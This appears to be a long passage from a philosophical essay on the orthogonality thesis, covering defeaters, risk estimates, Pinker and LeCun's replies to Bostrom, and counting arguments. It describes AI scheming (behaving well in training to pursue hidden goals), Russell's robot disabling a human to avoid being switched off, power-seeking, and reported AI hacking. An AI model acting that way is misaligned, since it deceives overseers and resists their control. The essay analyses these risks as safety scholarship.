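A lottery doesn't show that a bare possibility can defeat a belief. Pollock says that someone with one ticket out of a million shouldn't simply believe it will lose, even though she has an excellent reason to think so. His reason is that the same argument applies to every ticket, and one of them has to win, so the million conclusions can't all be true. This reasoning would apply to AI if people knew that exactly one of the first million superintelligences would have terrible goals. But the weak thesis could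 be true even if none of them did. Pollock also allows the ticket holder to conclude that she is very unlikely to win.

### If intelligence is supposed to guarantee good goals

Someone who believes in a guarantee can argue as follows:

1. This machine is superintelligent.
2. Any superintelligence must have good goals.
3. So this machine has good goals.

The weak thesis contradicts premise 2. If even one superintelligence with bad goals is possible, then superintelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, no matter how unlikely anyone is to build a bad one. Similarly, the mere possibility of a black swan refutes the claim that swans *have* to be white, though not the claim that all swans are white.

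Both sides need to mean the same kind of possibility. If the guarantee covers only superintelligences that people could build, a malevolent one that is only logically possible doesn't refute it. Refuting it requires the more demanding version of the weak thesis.

Strictly speaking, the weak thesis doesn't undercut this argument. The argument is deductive, and as Pollock points out, nobody can rationally reject the conclusion of a deductive argument without rejecting a premise. The thesis contradicts premise 2. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case, in which Mark believes that his computer has a hardware problem because his wife says that Peter, a computer expert, told her so. Mark then learns that she actually heard it from John, who knows little about computers. He no longer has a reason to believe that there is a hardware problem, though there may still be one.

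In conversation, though, people rarely state premise 2. They say that the machine will be good *because* it will be so intelligent. Pollock notes that people often leave background premises out of their reasons. In this shorter form of the argument, the weak thesis acts as an undercutter, because it attacks the connection between the reason and the conclusion. In both cases, the machine's intelligence no longer supports the conclusion that it will be good, but nothing yet shows that it will be bad.

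A defeater only works on someone who has reason to accept it. Believers in the guarantee will deny the weak thesis, so defenders of the thesis have to argue for it. Bostrom finds some support in David Hume's theory that beliefs can't motivate action without a desire. Bostrom writes that this would help the thesis by "undercutting one possible objection to it", which is that enough intelligence might bring certain beliefs and that these would necessarily produce certain motives. He is using "undercutting" to describe the effect of Hume's theory on an objection to the thesis, not the effect of the thesis on the presumption of benevolence.

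Bostrom doesn't depend on Hume. He describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves:

- The agent might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation.
- An agent could be as intelligent as we like without ever acquiring the beliefs in question.
- A mind might be so alien that it had nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

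He adds that an agent might be superb at choosing means to its ends but lack some other faculty it would need to fully understand moral facts. He doesn't show that any of these minds is likely, and he doesn't have to, because one that is really possible would be enough to refute the guarantee. This puts the weak thesis in a strong position, though a philosopher who is confident that understanding morality compels any mind to be moral will still say that some of these descriptions are incoherent.

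Some people may never have had an argument for the presumption. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a third type of defeater, the *no-reason defeater*, which it takes from Michael Bergmann. For example, Johnny believes that he will turn into a zombie when he dies, but on reflection he can't find any reason for this belief and realizes he ought to have one. Someone who has always assumed that a brilliant machine would be kind may be in a similar position. Hearing about the paperclip maximizer could prompt them to look for a reason. They might then find a good one, such as a tendency or a plan for designing the machine, which the weak thesis doesn't refute.

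### If smarter agents are only supposed to tend to be better

An argument from a tendency looks similar, but it isn't deductive:

1. This machine is highly intelligent.
2. Highly intelligent agents usually have good goals.
3. So this machine (presumably) has good goals.

Pollock calls this form of reasoning the *statistical syllogism* and uses it to conclude that his keys will fall. The word "usually" already allows for exceptions, so the possibility of a paperclip maximizer weakens the presumption of benevolence no more than the possibility of a tornado weakens Pollock's expectation about his keys.

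Railton suggests that intelligence and moral responsiveness develop together. Dung accepts that such a tendency is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, and yet "would undermine arguments for existential risk from AI". He adds that it may conflict with the spirit of the thesis, but only what the thesis actually claims can count against Railton's suggestion. To answer Railton, Dung therefore needs a separate argument about moral understanding and motivation.

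In his 2012 paper, Bostrom warns only that we can't assume a superintelligence will "necessarily" be benevolent. The weak thesis supports this claim because the claim only denies that benevolence is guaranteed. Without the word "necessarily", the claim would be about what we can reasonably expect, which needs more support than a possibility can give.

In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Pollock (1986) states a rule for what would undercut an inference of this kind. Suppose someone infers that a thing is F because it is G and most Gs are F. The inference fails if they learn that the thing is also H, and that being F is less common among things that are both G and H:

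prob(F | G and H) < prob(F | G)

His example is a theorem in a topology textbook by an eminent topologist. Theorems in such books are very probably true, so a reader has a strong reason to believe this one. The reader then learns from a review that the author made a subtle error early in chapter 5 that affects many later theorems, and this theorem is in chapter 5. Theorems in that position are much less likely to be true. Merely knowing that textbooks can contain errors wouldn't have weakened the reader's reason to believe the theorem, because the original estimate already took that possibility into account.

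In the argument about AI, G is being highly intelligent, F is having good goals, and H is being a machine. To undercut the tendency by this rule, a critic has to show that good goals are less common among highly intelligent machines than among highly intelligent agents in general. The weak thesis implies only that intelligence doesn't ensure good goals, which someone who believes in a mere tendency already accepts.

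We don't know how often highly intelligent machines have good goals. That is a problem, but it isn't an undercutter under Pollock's rule, which requires a reason to think the probability is lower. In *Probable Probabilities*, Pollock (2007) points out that even if we know how common something is among Qs and how common it is among Rs, the mathematics of probability allows it any probability from 0 to 1 among things that are both. So even with reliable figures for intelligent agents and for machines, we couldn't deduce the figure for intelligent machines. The basic approach he describes, similar to how insurers set their rates, is to use the narrowest group for which figures exist. A believer in the tendency could therefore rely on the record of intelligent agents until someone produces a better one.

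This defense works only if the record covers intelligent agents in general, but nearly all the evidence comes from humans.

### Minds with a common origin

Pollock also mentions an undercutter that applies directly to this problem, which is that the sample behind a generalization wasn't random. This objection undermines the sample as evidence for the generalization without showing that the generalization is false. Suppose someone who has seen a thousand white swans learns that they all came from the same lake. She should become less confident that swans elsewhere are white, even if she has no reason to think that any of them are black.

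Bostrom's 2012 paper opens with a reason to think that humans are a sample of this kind. He asks readers to picture a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us only because we are used to comparing people with other people. Their brains had the same layers, types of neurons and chemical messengers.

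We are also quick to assume that other minds resemble ours. Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers that showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently thought of her as inherently attractive, and didn't ask why a giant insect with a completely different evolutionary history would be attracted to her.

An AI, Bostrom argues, could be much less like us than an alien. The alien would at least have evolved, so it would probably care about things like food, injury, predators and its offspring. If it belonged to a social species, it might also be loyal to its group, resent freeloaders and worry about its reputation. An AI wouldn't have to care about any of these things. We can turn this contrast into an argument against the tendency:

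1. The evidence that intelligence goes with good goals comes almost entirely from humans.
2. Humans evolved in social groups, which could explain why they care about others.
3. Machines don't have this history.
4. So the human evidence is a poor guide to the goals of intelligent machines.

A believer in the tendency might reply that the evidence comes from comparing humans with each other. All humans evolved, so their common origin can't explain why the smarter or better educated ones behave better, if they do. But intelligence and education may only help people act on concerns they already have, as with the man who stops supporting slavery. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about how a machine without those concerns would behave.

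This argument undercuts the presumption of benevolence because step 2 gives a specific reason to distrust the sample. The weak thesis gives no such reason. Bostrom's text puts the two close together. His remark that an artificial mind "need not care" about what evolved creatures care about only restates the weak thesis, while his account of where human motives come from counts against the tendency.

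The argument has a weakness, though, because having seen high intelligence come from only one cause can support two opposite conclusions. A different cause might produce intelligence without the concern for others. Or perhaps only that cause, or a close imitation of it, can produce high intelligence at all. In that case, a highly intelligent machine would have to share much of our history and might share our motives too.

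When Bostrom was writing in 2012, evolution was the only process that had produced anything with broad intelligence. That is no longer safe to say, because today's leading AI systems can do a great deal of demanding intellectual work. They didn't evolve in social groups, so the second lesson is hard to accept in its strictest form. These systems have never had to raise children or escape from predators, but they learned from an enormous amount of writing by humans, whose minds evolved under those pressures. Step 3 is therefore only partly true of them.

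Bostrom allows for a closer connection of this kind. He lists inheritance as one way to predict what a superintelligence will want. A detailed digital copy of a human brain might keep the person's motives, even after it was enhanced to superintelligence, but he warns that the copying or the enhancement could easily corrupt them. A language model is less closely connected to human beings, since it learns from what people wrote and doesn't copy their brains, so there is at least as much reason for caution.

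Even if machines do inherit human motives, this doesn't restore the argument that a machine will be good because it is intelligent. It supports a different argument, that a machine that learned from people will be somewhat like them. That argument would apply to a machine of modest intelligence too, and it doesn't establish benevolence, because people can be cruel as well as kind.

On balance, the common origin of human minds weakens the argument from a tendency without destroying it. A defeater can be partial, since McGrath counts a loss of some support as defeat. It can also be defeated itself, as when the friend's warning about Herbert leaves the case for white swans intact. If very capable machines with little connection to human culture turned out to be kind, there would be much less reason to worry about the human sample. Systems that learned from human writing are weaker evidence because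 they are only partly a new sample.

### If developers are supposed to build in good goals

Someone who expects AI to be benevolent by design argues that developers want harmless machines and will know how to make them. The weak thesis gives no reason to doubt this. If anything, it favors the developers, since it implies that a highly intelligent machine can have harmless goals.

Bostrom lists design first among the ways to predict a superintelligence's behavior. If its makers can build a goal system that reliably pursues the goal they chose, we can predict that the machine will pursue that goal. This prediction depends on whether they can build such a system, and Dung ends his defense of the orthogonality thesis by saying that the thesis leaves open how hard it is to deliberately give an advanced AI morally appropriate goals.

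This is like a visitor to the factory who believes the widgets are red because she has seen the paint order. Learning about the red lights wouldn't weaken her belief, since she wasn't relying on how the widgets looked. To doubt it, she would need evidence that the painting machine often uses the wrong color. The equivalent for AI is evidence that developers' methods don't reliably produce the goals they intend.

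In 1998, Yudkowsky hoped that a superintelligence searching for correct answers would overcome errors in its original design. Anyone who trusts designers partly for this reason is relying on the machine's intelligence as well as its design. If the weak thesis is true, intelligence doesn't guarantee that the machine will correct its designers' mistakes, so their own work has to be better than it would otherwise need to be.

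### A parallel in the problem of evil

Philosophers of religion have long argued about a case in which a possibility is all that one side needs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Problem of Evil* describes the claim of J. L. Mackie (1955) and others that these four statements can't all be true:

- God is all-powerful.
- God is all-knowing.
- God is perfectly good.
- Evil exists.

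Some critics of religious belief argue that a perfectly good God would want to prevent evil, and that an all-powerful and all-knowing God could. In *The Free Will Defence*, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga says that most contemporary critics who argue this way claim to find a logical inconsistency in religious belief.

This is a very strong claim, so a modest reply can answer it. A set of statements is consistent if they could all be true together, however unlikely that is. So a defender only needs to describe a possible situation in which God has a good reason to allow evil. The encyclopedia gives the example of a mother who lets someone hurt her baby daughter in order to vaccinate her against polio. She would seem like a terrible parent to anyone who didn't know the reason.

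Plantinga suggests that free will is enormously valuable, and that even God can't give people the freedom to choose between right and wrong and also ensure that they always choose right. He doesn't have to show that this is why evil exists. As Pereboom explains, a defense of this sort puts forward a hypothesis "not as true, nor even as plausible, but simply as possible".

There is another version of the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Evil* distinguishes incompatibility arguments like Mackie's from *evidential* ones, on which the evil in the world counts as evidence against God. Plantinga's possible reason doesn't answer these, because something can be possible and still be very improbable. The presumption of benevolence comes in the same two strengths:

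| | Claim of impossibility | Claim about evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Problem of evil** | God and evil can't both exist. | The evil we see makes it unlikely that God exists. |
| **Presumption of benevolence** | Superintelligence and bad goals can't go together. | Superintelligence makes bad goals unlikely. |

A possible case is enough to refute either claim in the middle column, but neither claim in the right column. Defenders of the weak thesis can use such a case against someone who thinks benevolence is guaranteed, as Plantinga does against someone who thinks God and evil are incompatible. They can't use it against someone who thinks only that intelligent agents tend to be benevolent, just as Plantinga can't use his against an opponent who says only that God is improbable.

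The parallel also shows that a claim that something is possible may itself need defending. Many philosophers think that Plantinga succeeded, and Encyclopedia.pub quotes Robert Adams as saying it is fair to say that he "has solved this problem". But it also quotes William Rowe, who accepts the defense provided that incompatibilism is true. Incompatibilism is the view that nobody can be free if earlier causes determine everything they do, and philosophers disagree about it. Similarly, the weak thesis defeats the guarantee only if a superintelligent villain is not ruled out by some connection between understanding morality and acting on it.

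### What to believe once the support is gone

Where it succeeds, the weak thesis shows only that we can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence. Showing that a superintelligence could have bad goals gives no reason to expect them, just as Plantinga gives no reason to believe in God by showing that God and evil could both exist.

Losing support for a conclusion is not evidence for the opposite conclusion. The factory visitor who learns about the red lights should ignore how the widgets look and go by what else she knows. She shouldn't decide that they are blue, or that there is a 50 percent chance that they are red, or keep calling them red just because nobody has shown that they aren't.

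Her conclusion about the color then depends on what else she knows. If she has seen an order for red widgets, she can still be confident that they are red. If she knows that the factory makes equal numbers of widgets in a thousand colors and mixes them at random, she should think that any particular widget is very unlikely to be red. But her knowledge of how the factory chooses colors makes red unlikely, not the lights. To conclude that a superintelligence will probably have bad goals, people need the same kind of knowledge about how machines come to have their goals.

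## How much the premise changes an estimate of risk

People who worry about AI often estimate "p(doom)", which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The article warns that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Still, how much someone's estimate should change if they come to accept the weak thesis depends on what they believed before.

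### A simple model

The calculation uses two quantities:

- *q* is a person's credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that high intelligence guarantees good goals.
- *m* is the probability that a superintelligence will have dangerous goals if intelligence doesn't guarantee good ones.

To keep things simple, suppose that someone will build a superintelligence, and that it will cause a catastrophe if its goals are dangerous and not otherwise. If the guarantee holds, the risk is zero. If it doesn't, the risk is *m*. The person's estimate is the average of the two, weighted by how likely they think each case is:

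risk before = *q* × 0 + (1 − *q*) × *m* = (1 − *q*)*m*

Someone who accepts the weak thesis gives up the guarantee. Their *q* falls to zero and their estimate rises to *m*. Dividing *m* by (1 − *q*)*m* shows that the estimate has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − *q*). The last two columns of this table show what happens if *m* is 20 percent:

| *q* | Factor | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
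| 0 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.05 | about 1.05 | 19% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2% | 20% |

For someone in the top row, the premise makes no difference to the estimate. Caplan is probably in or near that row, since he agreed at once that AIs are not automatically nice. The young Yudkowsky, who thought that superintelligence would necessarily bring "supermorality", belongs in the bottom row or below it. The factor grows without limit as *q* approaches 1, so a premise that one reader finds trivial can lead another to change their plans completely.

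The risk can be small even when the factor is large. If *q* is 0.9 and *m* is 1 percent, accepting the thesis raises the estimate tenfold, from 0.1 percent to 1 percent.

### An estimate of 8 percent

The 2023 forum post *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* gives the thesis a roughly 50 percent chance of being true, based on an argument from moral realism, and puts the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8 percent. If all of that 8 percent lies in the case where the thesis holds, fully accepting the thesis would double the estimate to about 16 percent (0.08 / 0.5).

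The post uses the same multiplication in the other direction, though it doesn't break the figure down this way. It says that a reader who was 99 percent sure that everyone will die, and who finds its philosophical views plausible, should now be only about 50 percent sure, which is 0.5 × 0.99, rounded up.

The doubling is the largest increase this author's figures allow. Some of the 8 percent may come from dangers that would exist even if superintelligence guaranteed good goals, such as people misusing weaker systems. If the risk with guaranteed good goals were 4 percent, *m* would have to be 12 percent for the average to be 8, and accepting the thesis would raise the estimate by only half. If the risk were 8 percent in both cases, accepting the thesis would not change the estimate.

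It's also unclear whether the author's *q* is 0.5, since the author concedes that absurd preferences are possible "in theory". Any part of the 50 percent that reflects a view about which goals are likely belongs in *m*, and the weak thesis doesn't contradict it.

### An estimate with *q* written down

Few people state their *q* as a separate number. The blogger Liam Robins (2026) does so in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, where he assigns a probability to each of several claims that would count against doom. He gives "Intelligence yields moral goodness" 15 percent, down from 30 percent a year earlier, because he has become somewhat more skeptical of moral realism and has seen increasingly intelligent AI systems do things they admit are wrong, such as hacking into other people's databases. He calls this evidence fairly weak.

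From all the claims together, Robins calculates a 42.22 percent chance of doom. With *q* at 0.15, the simple formula implies that accepting the weak thesis would raise this to about 50 percent. Working through his own figures gives only about 46 percent:

| Source of doom | *q* = 0.15 | *q* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile AI takes over | 32.9% | 38.7% |
| No AI tries to take over, but things go badly anyway | 9.3% | 7.6% |
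| Total | 42.2% | 46.4% |

The top row grows by the factor in the formula, 1/0.85. The row below it shrinks because cases in which the AI would have been good become cases in which it might not be. The simple model omits such cases because, in that model, good goals always lead to a good outcome.

Robins then adjusts his total for the opinions of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. Their median estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88 percent. He gives their estimate a weight of 60 percent and his own 40 percent, which produces the 17.42 percent in his title. With *q* at zero, the result would be about 19 percent, so the premise changes his estimate by less than two percentage points.

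Even this reduction may be too large, because "intelligence yields moral goodness" could mean either that intelligence guarantees goodness or that it usually brings it. If Robins means the second, the weak thesis gives him no reason to lower his 15 percent at all.

### What the premise leaves alone

Accepting the weak thesis can raise a person's estimate of risk to *m* at most, and it doesn't help them work out what *m* is. The value of *m* depends on how machines come to have their goals, and most of the present disagreement about risk seems to be about that.

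Robins's estimate of 42 percent is nearly 50 times the superforecasters' 0.88 percent, although the two figures don't measure exactly the same event. If the superforecasters disagreed with him only about whether intelligence guarantees good goals, they would have to be about 98 percent sure that it does, using the simple model with *m* at 50 percent. In Robins's fuller calculation, even certainty wouldn't explain the gap, because the cases in which no AI tries to take over would still leave a risk of about 19 percent. It's much more likely that the superforecasters disagree with him about other things.

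Other estimates don't mention the guarantee. *The Basic Case For Doom* has four steps: people will build superintelligent AI, it will pursue long-term goals, nobody will be able to give it the goals we want, and an AI with the wrong goals will kill everyone or do something similarly bad. A reader who gives each step a 50 percent chance gets 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. Someone who believed in the guarantee could express that belief only by rejecting one of the last two steps.

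The blogger Bentham's Bulldog does something similar in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to which the alignment researcher Max Harms wrote a reply. The review lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe, with the chance of each if the others fail:

- Nobody builds superintelligent agents (10 percent).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70 percent).
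- More sophisticated alignment methods work (70 percent).
- A near miss frightens people into shutting the AI down (60 percent).
- The AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone (20 percent).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 percent. The blogger thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares would give the second item about zero chance of succeeding. That change alone replaces the first 0.3 with about 1 and raises the result to 8.6 percent. The weak thesis would raise the estimate as much only for someone who started out 70 percent sure that intelligence guarantees good goals.

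### When accepting the thesis might change *m*

The model assumes that *m* stays the same when a person accepts the weak thesis. This assumption is sound if the thesis is all they learn, because *m* was already their probability of dangerous goals given that there is no guarantee. But people usually accept the thesis because of an argument or evidence, which can also change *m*.

The hacking incidents that made Robins doubt the guarantee could also make him think that dangerous goals are more common than he had supposed. Armstrong's argument for the thesis could have the opposite effect. He argues that people who can build AI at all could build it with almost any goal, and a reader who finds this convincing may become more confident that developers can choose a good one. The LessWrong user whose estimate of the risk rose "radically" after a video about the thesis may have started with a high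 *q*, or the video may have changed their *m* too.

If someone accepts the thesis only partly, so that *q* falls to *q*′ instead of zero, the estimate grows by a factor of (1 − *q*′)/(1 − *q*). When Robins lowered *q* from 30 percent to 15 percent, the part of his estimate that involves a hostile AI grew by a factor of 0.85/0.70, or about 21 percent, leaving aside his other changes of mind.

Another assumption is that everyone who rejects the weak thesis does so because they expect intelligence to bring good goals. In principle, someone could reject it because they think intelligence always brings bad ones.

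### The same premise as a reason for calm

Suppose a person has credence *r* that high intelligence guarantees dangerous goals, and no credence that it guarantees safe ones. If *m* is their estimate of the risk when neither guarantee holds, their overall estimate is *r* + (1 − *r*)*m*. The weak thesis contradicts both guarantees, so accepting it lowers their estimate to *m*. If *r* is 50 percent and *m* is 20 percent, the estimate falls from 60 percent to 20 percent.

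The thesis can raise or lower an estimate of risk because it applies equally to good and bad goals. As Bostrom recognizes, it allows for a superintelligence that values human welfare.

Two well-known skeptics about AI catastrophe use the separation of intelligence from goals in this way. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) complains that stories about robot uprisings project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says it doesn't include the goals: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that despots and serial killers exist because natural selection shaped the brains of one species of primate, and he sees no reason for a designed machine to resemble them.

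He repeats the argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and adds that an artificial mind could just as easily think like a shmoo, a comic-strip creature so generous that it uses its ingenuity to barbecue itself for people to eat. The shmoo and the paperclip maximizer are used to draw opposite conclusions about risk, but both illustrate that a very clever mind could want something very strange.

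The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador make a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They say that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate, just as horns don't. People associate intelligence with dominance because it helped our ancestors win social status, but female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. They add that AI didn't evolve, so it had no need to develop a survival instinct, and its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

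That last phrase is close to the weak thesis. Pinker and LeCun therefore accept Bostrom's premise but disagree with him about the danger, so the premise alone can't settle the question. Their argument works against anyone who thinks that intelligence brings a desire for power, but Bostrom doesn't think that. He warns as firmly as they do against expecting machines to have human passions.

### Domination without a desire to dominate

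Bostrom's reason for worry is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different final goals would often have reasons to use the same means. A machine whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi would often have a reason to take resources and remove threats, as the paperclip maximizer would.

He anticipates the complaint that machines lack the necessary drives. Most people fill out tax returns without having a "drive" to do so, he notes, because it averts trouble that would get in the way of other things they want. A machine could preserve itself for the same kind of reason. Even a modest goal might not limit what the machine does. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recheck the count, if nothing else seemed more worthwhile.

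The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point to LeCun in an online discussion of the Scientific American article. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, but it has a button that disables the human first. If there is any chance of being switched off and pressing the button doesn't reduce its reward, the robot's best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing it, even if nobody gave the robot a survival instinct.

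LeCun answered that designers would have to be unbelievably stupid to build a powerful machine with such a goal and no safeguards. He said nobody would build a car without brakes either. Pinker similarly thinks the paperclip story requires humans brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. In 2015, he also expected slow progress to leave plenty of time for such tests. That expectation is now a much weaker reason for confidence, since Robins describes a single year of massive improvement in AI agents and breakthroughs in mathematics.

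Pinker also answers that a machine clever enough to turn the world into paperclips would be clever enough to understand what its makers had meant, because interpreting people's intentions is part of intelligence, as is balancing conflicting goals. This answer conflicts with his own premise that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If that premise is true, a machine can understand perfectly what people meant and have no wish to do it. It can also balance its goals very well without human safety being one of them.

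Both men's remaining argument is that designers will give machines safe goals and catch their mistakes in time. This is a reason to think that *m* is low, but the separation of intelligence from motivation can't establish it.

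## What must be added to show that misaligned goals are likely

Bostrom, Pinker and LeCun all separate intelligence from goals, and they disagree about the danger because they disagree about which goals machines will have. Anyone who thinks misaligned goals are likely needs a **bridging premise**, a further claim that takes the argument from "misaligned goals are possible" to "misaligned goals are likely". But a bridging premise seems to leave the weak thesis with nothing to do:

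1. The weak thesis alone doesn't show that misaligned goals are likely.
2. A true bridging premise does show that they are likely.
3. Anything likely is also possible.
4. So an argument with a bridging premise already implies that misaligned goals are possible, and the weak thesis is redundant.

On this view, the weak thesis is either insufficient or redundant. For example, it is redundant in Carlsmith's argument, whose six premises don't include it.

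The dilemma is flawed because a bridging premise implies only that *some* misaligned goals are compatible with high intelligence, while the weak orthogonality thesis covers nearly all goals. But pointing this out does little to defend the thesis, because the catastrophe argument needs only one dangerous goal.

The other fault is in step 3. A detective may have good reason to think that Fred is probably the killer when Fred was in fact abroad and couldn't have done it. So something can be likely on a person's evidence and still be impossible. But the detective can't consistently be more confident that Fred did it than that he was able to do it. The same holds for AI:

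P(misaligned goals) ≤ P(misaligned goals are possible)

Someone who is 90 percent sure that superintelligence guarantees good goals can't put the chance of bad goals above 10 percent. A bridging premise won't convince this person that bad goals are likely unless something also weakens their belief in the guarantee.

### Defending the bridging premise

Defenders of the weak thesis can reply that its role is to defend the bridging premise against an objection. Suppose a prosecutor says that Fred committed a crime, and Fred's lawyer says he was abroad. Evidence that Fred was in town rebuts the alibi, and the jury shouldn't convict him until someone has rebutted it. But the evidence isn't an extra step in the case against him, since he couldn't have committed the crime without being in town. Similarly, the arguments for the weak thesis rebut the claim that a superintelligence couldn't have bad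 goals.

The prosecutor needs separate evidence against Fred's alibi if the rest of the case rests on his debts and his temper. If a camera filmed the killing and Fred's face is clear, the film is enough to refute the alibi.

Observing a highly intelligent machine with bad goals would be like having the film. A theoretical argument that bad goals are numerous, or easy to build, is more like the evidence about Fred's debts, because someone who believes in the guarantee can accept that argument for simple machines and say that superintelligent ones are different.

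Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so even the best experiments are on weaker systems. Someone who believes that intelligence guarantees good goals could therefore reply that the guarantee begins only above some level of intelligence. A commenter made a similar suggestion to Armstrong, that machines might need philosophical ability to improve themselves beyond a certain point. The arguments for the weak thesis are useful against this reply, but they add nothing to a well-supported bridging premise for readers who never believed in a guarantee.

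So the reply succeeds, but it leaves the thesis only a limited role. The rest of the case depends on the bridging premise, and people who expect misaligned goals have proposed at least three versions of it.

### Are most possible goals bad?

One bridging premise is that most possible goals are bad for people, so a machine's goal probably will be too. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post that criticizes this reasoning, describes it roughly as follows:

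1. A superintelligent AI's goal will fall somewhere in a vast space of possible goals.
2. The goals compatible with human survival occupy a tiny corner of that space.
3. So, unless there is good reason to think that training strongly favors those goals, the AI's goal will probably be somewhere else.

The obvious objection is that developers don't draw goals at random. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) develops this objection against a version of the argument about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. A schemer can have almost any goal, because behaving well is a means to it, whereas an AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, from which proponents infer that training will probably produce one.

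Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. A neural network that has learned its training examples could respond to new ones in almost any way, and very few of those responses would be correct. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce networks that fail on new examples.

They apply this to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on only 992 of the pairs. That leaves 99,999,008 pairs, with 19,999 possible answers to each. Almost every way of assigning answers to those pairs gets nearly all of them wrong, but the network learned to solve problems it hadn't seen.

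Neural networks can learn the wrong patterns. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for doing well on the training data and badly on other data. The resulting networks had nearly perfect scores in training but scored below 53 percent on new data, where guessing would get 50. Their internal settings were usually close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5 percent. Ordinary training didn't produce the bad networks, even though they were nearby. The example shows that we may learn little about how likely a bad result is from the fact that it is possible.

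Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favor any of them. The rule works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. In general, the probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, if we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", any event has a 50 percent chance under the rule.

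*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. If someone draws a random straight line across the circle, how likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If we pick the line's two endpoints at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
- If we pick a random radius, and draw the line at right angles to it through a random point on it, the probability is 1/2.
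- If we pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

The share of "random" goals that are good depends on how we describe the space of goals and how we pick from it, so it has no correct value until we specify both.

### Replies to the objection

A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* replied that it hardly matters how we describe the space of possible minds, because friendly ones will be a tiny fraction of it unless we add a lot of specific information that favors them. The post's author answered with an example from biology. Very few of the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, since most would make blobs of brain tissue. But evolution made legs common among intelligent animals. The author said we don't know how hard it is to make a process that favors "don't kill us" in the same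 way.

The commenter is right that something has to favor good goals, but developers do add a lot of specific information by choosing the text a model learns from and the behavior they reward. As an illustration, he put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, then raised it to about 20 percent for a network that had first learned from human data, and to perhaps 50 percent after further training. He agreed that "almost all the work" is in figuring out how training changes the odds. If training can change them that much, the original count is a very poor guide to the result.

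Steven Byrnes gave a different reply in the comments on Belrose and Pope's post. He thinks a proper count, which counts combinations of a network's settings instead of the patterns they produce, doesn't predict that networks will fail on new examples. Simple patterns leave more settings free to vary, so many more combinations produce a simple pattern than a complicated one. The count therefore favors real addition over a long list of arbitrary answers.

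Byrnes also argued that we can't infer which goal an AI has from its success on new examples. Arbitrary goals, such as ones about aardvarks or abacuses, far outnumber the single goal of helpfulness. A capable schemer with any of these arbitrary goals would give the right answers in training as a means to its own goal, and it would behave as well on new tests as a helpful AI would.

This is a good reply to the parody, because a network that adds numbers has no goal that deception would serve. But it applies only to an AI that can already plan ahead and deceive its trainers, and that acquired its own goal before training could give it a better one. Byrnes accepts that counting arguments would be negligible evidence if there were other reasons to rule out this kind of scheming. So a defender needs more than a count of possible goals to show how such an AI would arise.

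Belrose and Pope overreach in the other direction when they put the chance of spontaneous scheming at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Refuting an argument for scheming isn't itself evidence that scheming won't happen. They do offer some further reasons. For example, they say that networks tend to learn patterns in which small changes in input make only small changes in output, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. A claim about how networks learn is the right kind of evidence, but they describe this one only briefly, and it doesn't justify so low a figure.

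### Counting the goals that favor power

The counting argument can also be made about power-seeking, without counting how many goals are bad in themselves. If most goals would give an agent a reason to seek power, an AI with an unknown goal would probably seek it. This is instrumental convergence again, and Tarsney proves a version of it.

His agent always chooses whatever has the best expected result by its own standards. To represent complete ignorance about those standards, he draws its *utility function*, the numbers it assigns to outcomes, at random under three conditions:

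- The draw doesn't favor any outcome. Swapping the numbers between outcomes makes no difference to the odds.
- Every range of possible utility functions has some chance of coming up.
- The agent almost certainly cares about something, so it doesn't give every outcome the same number.

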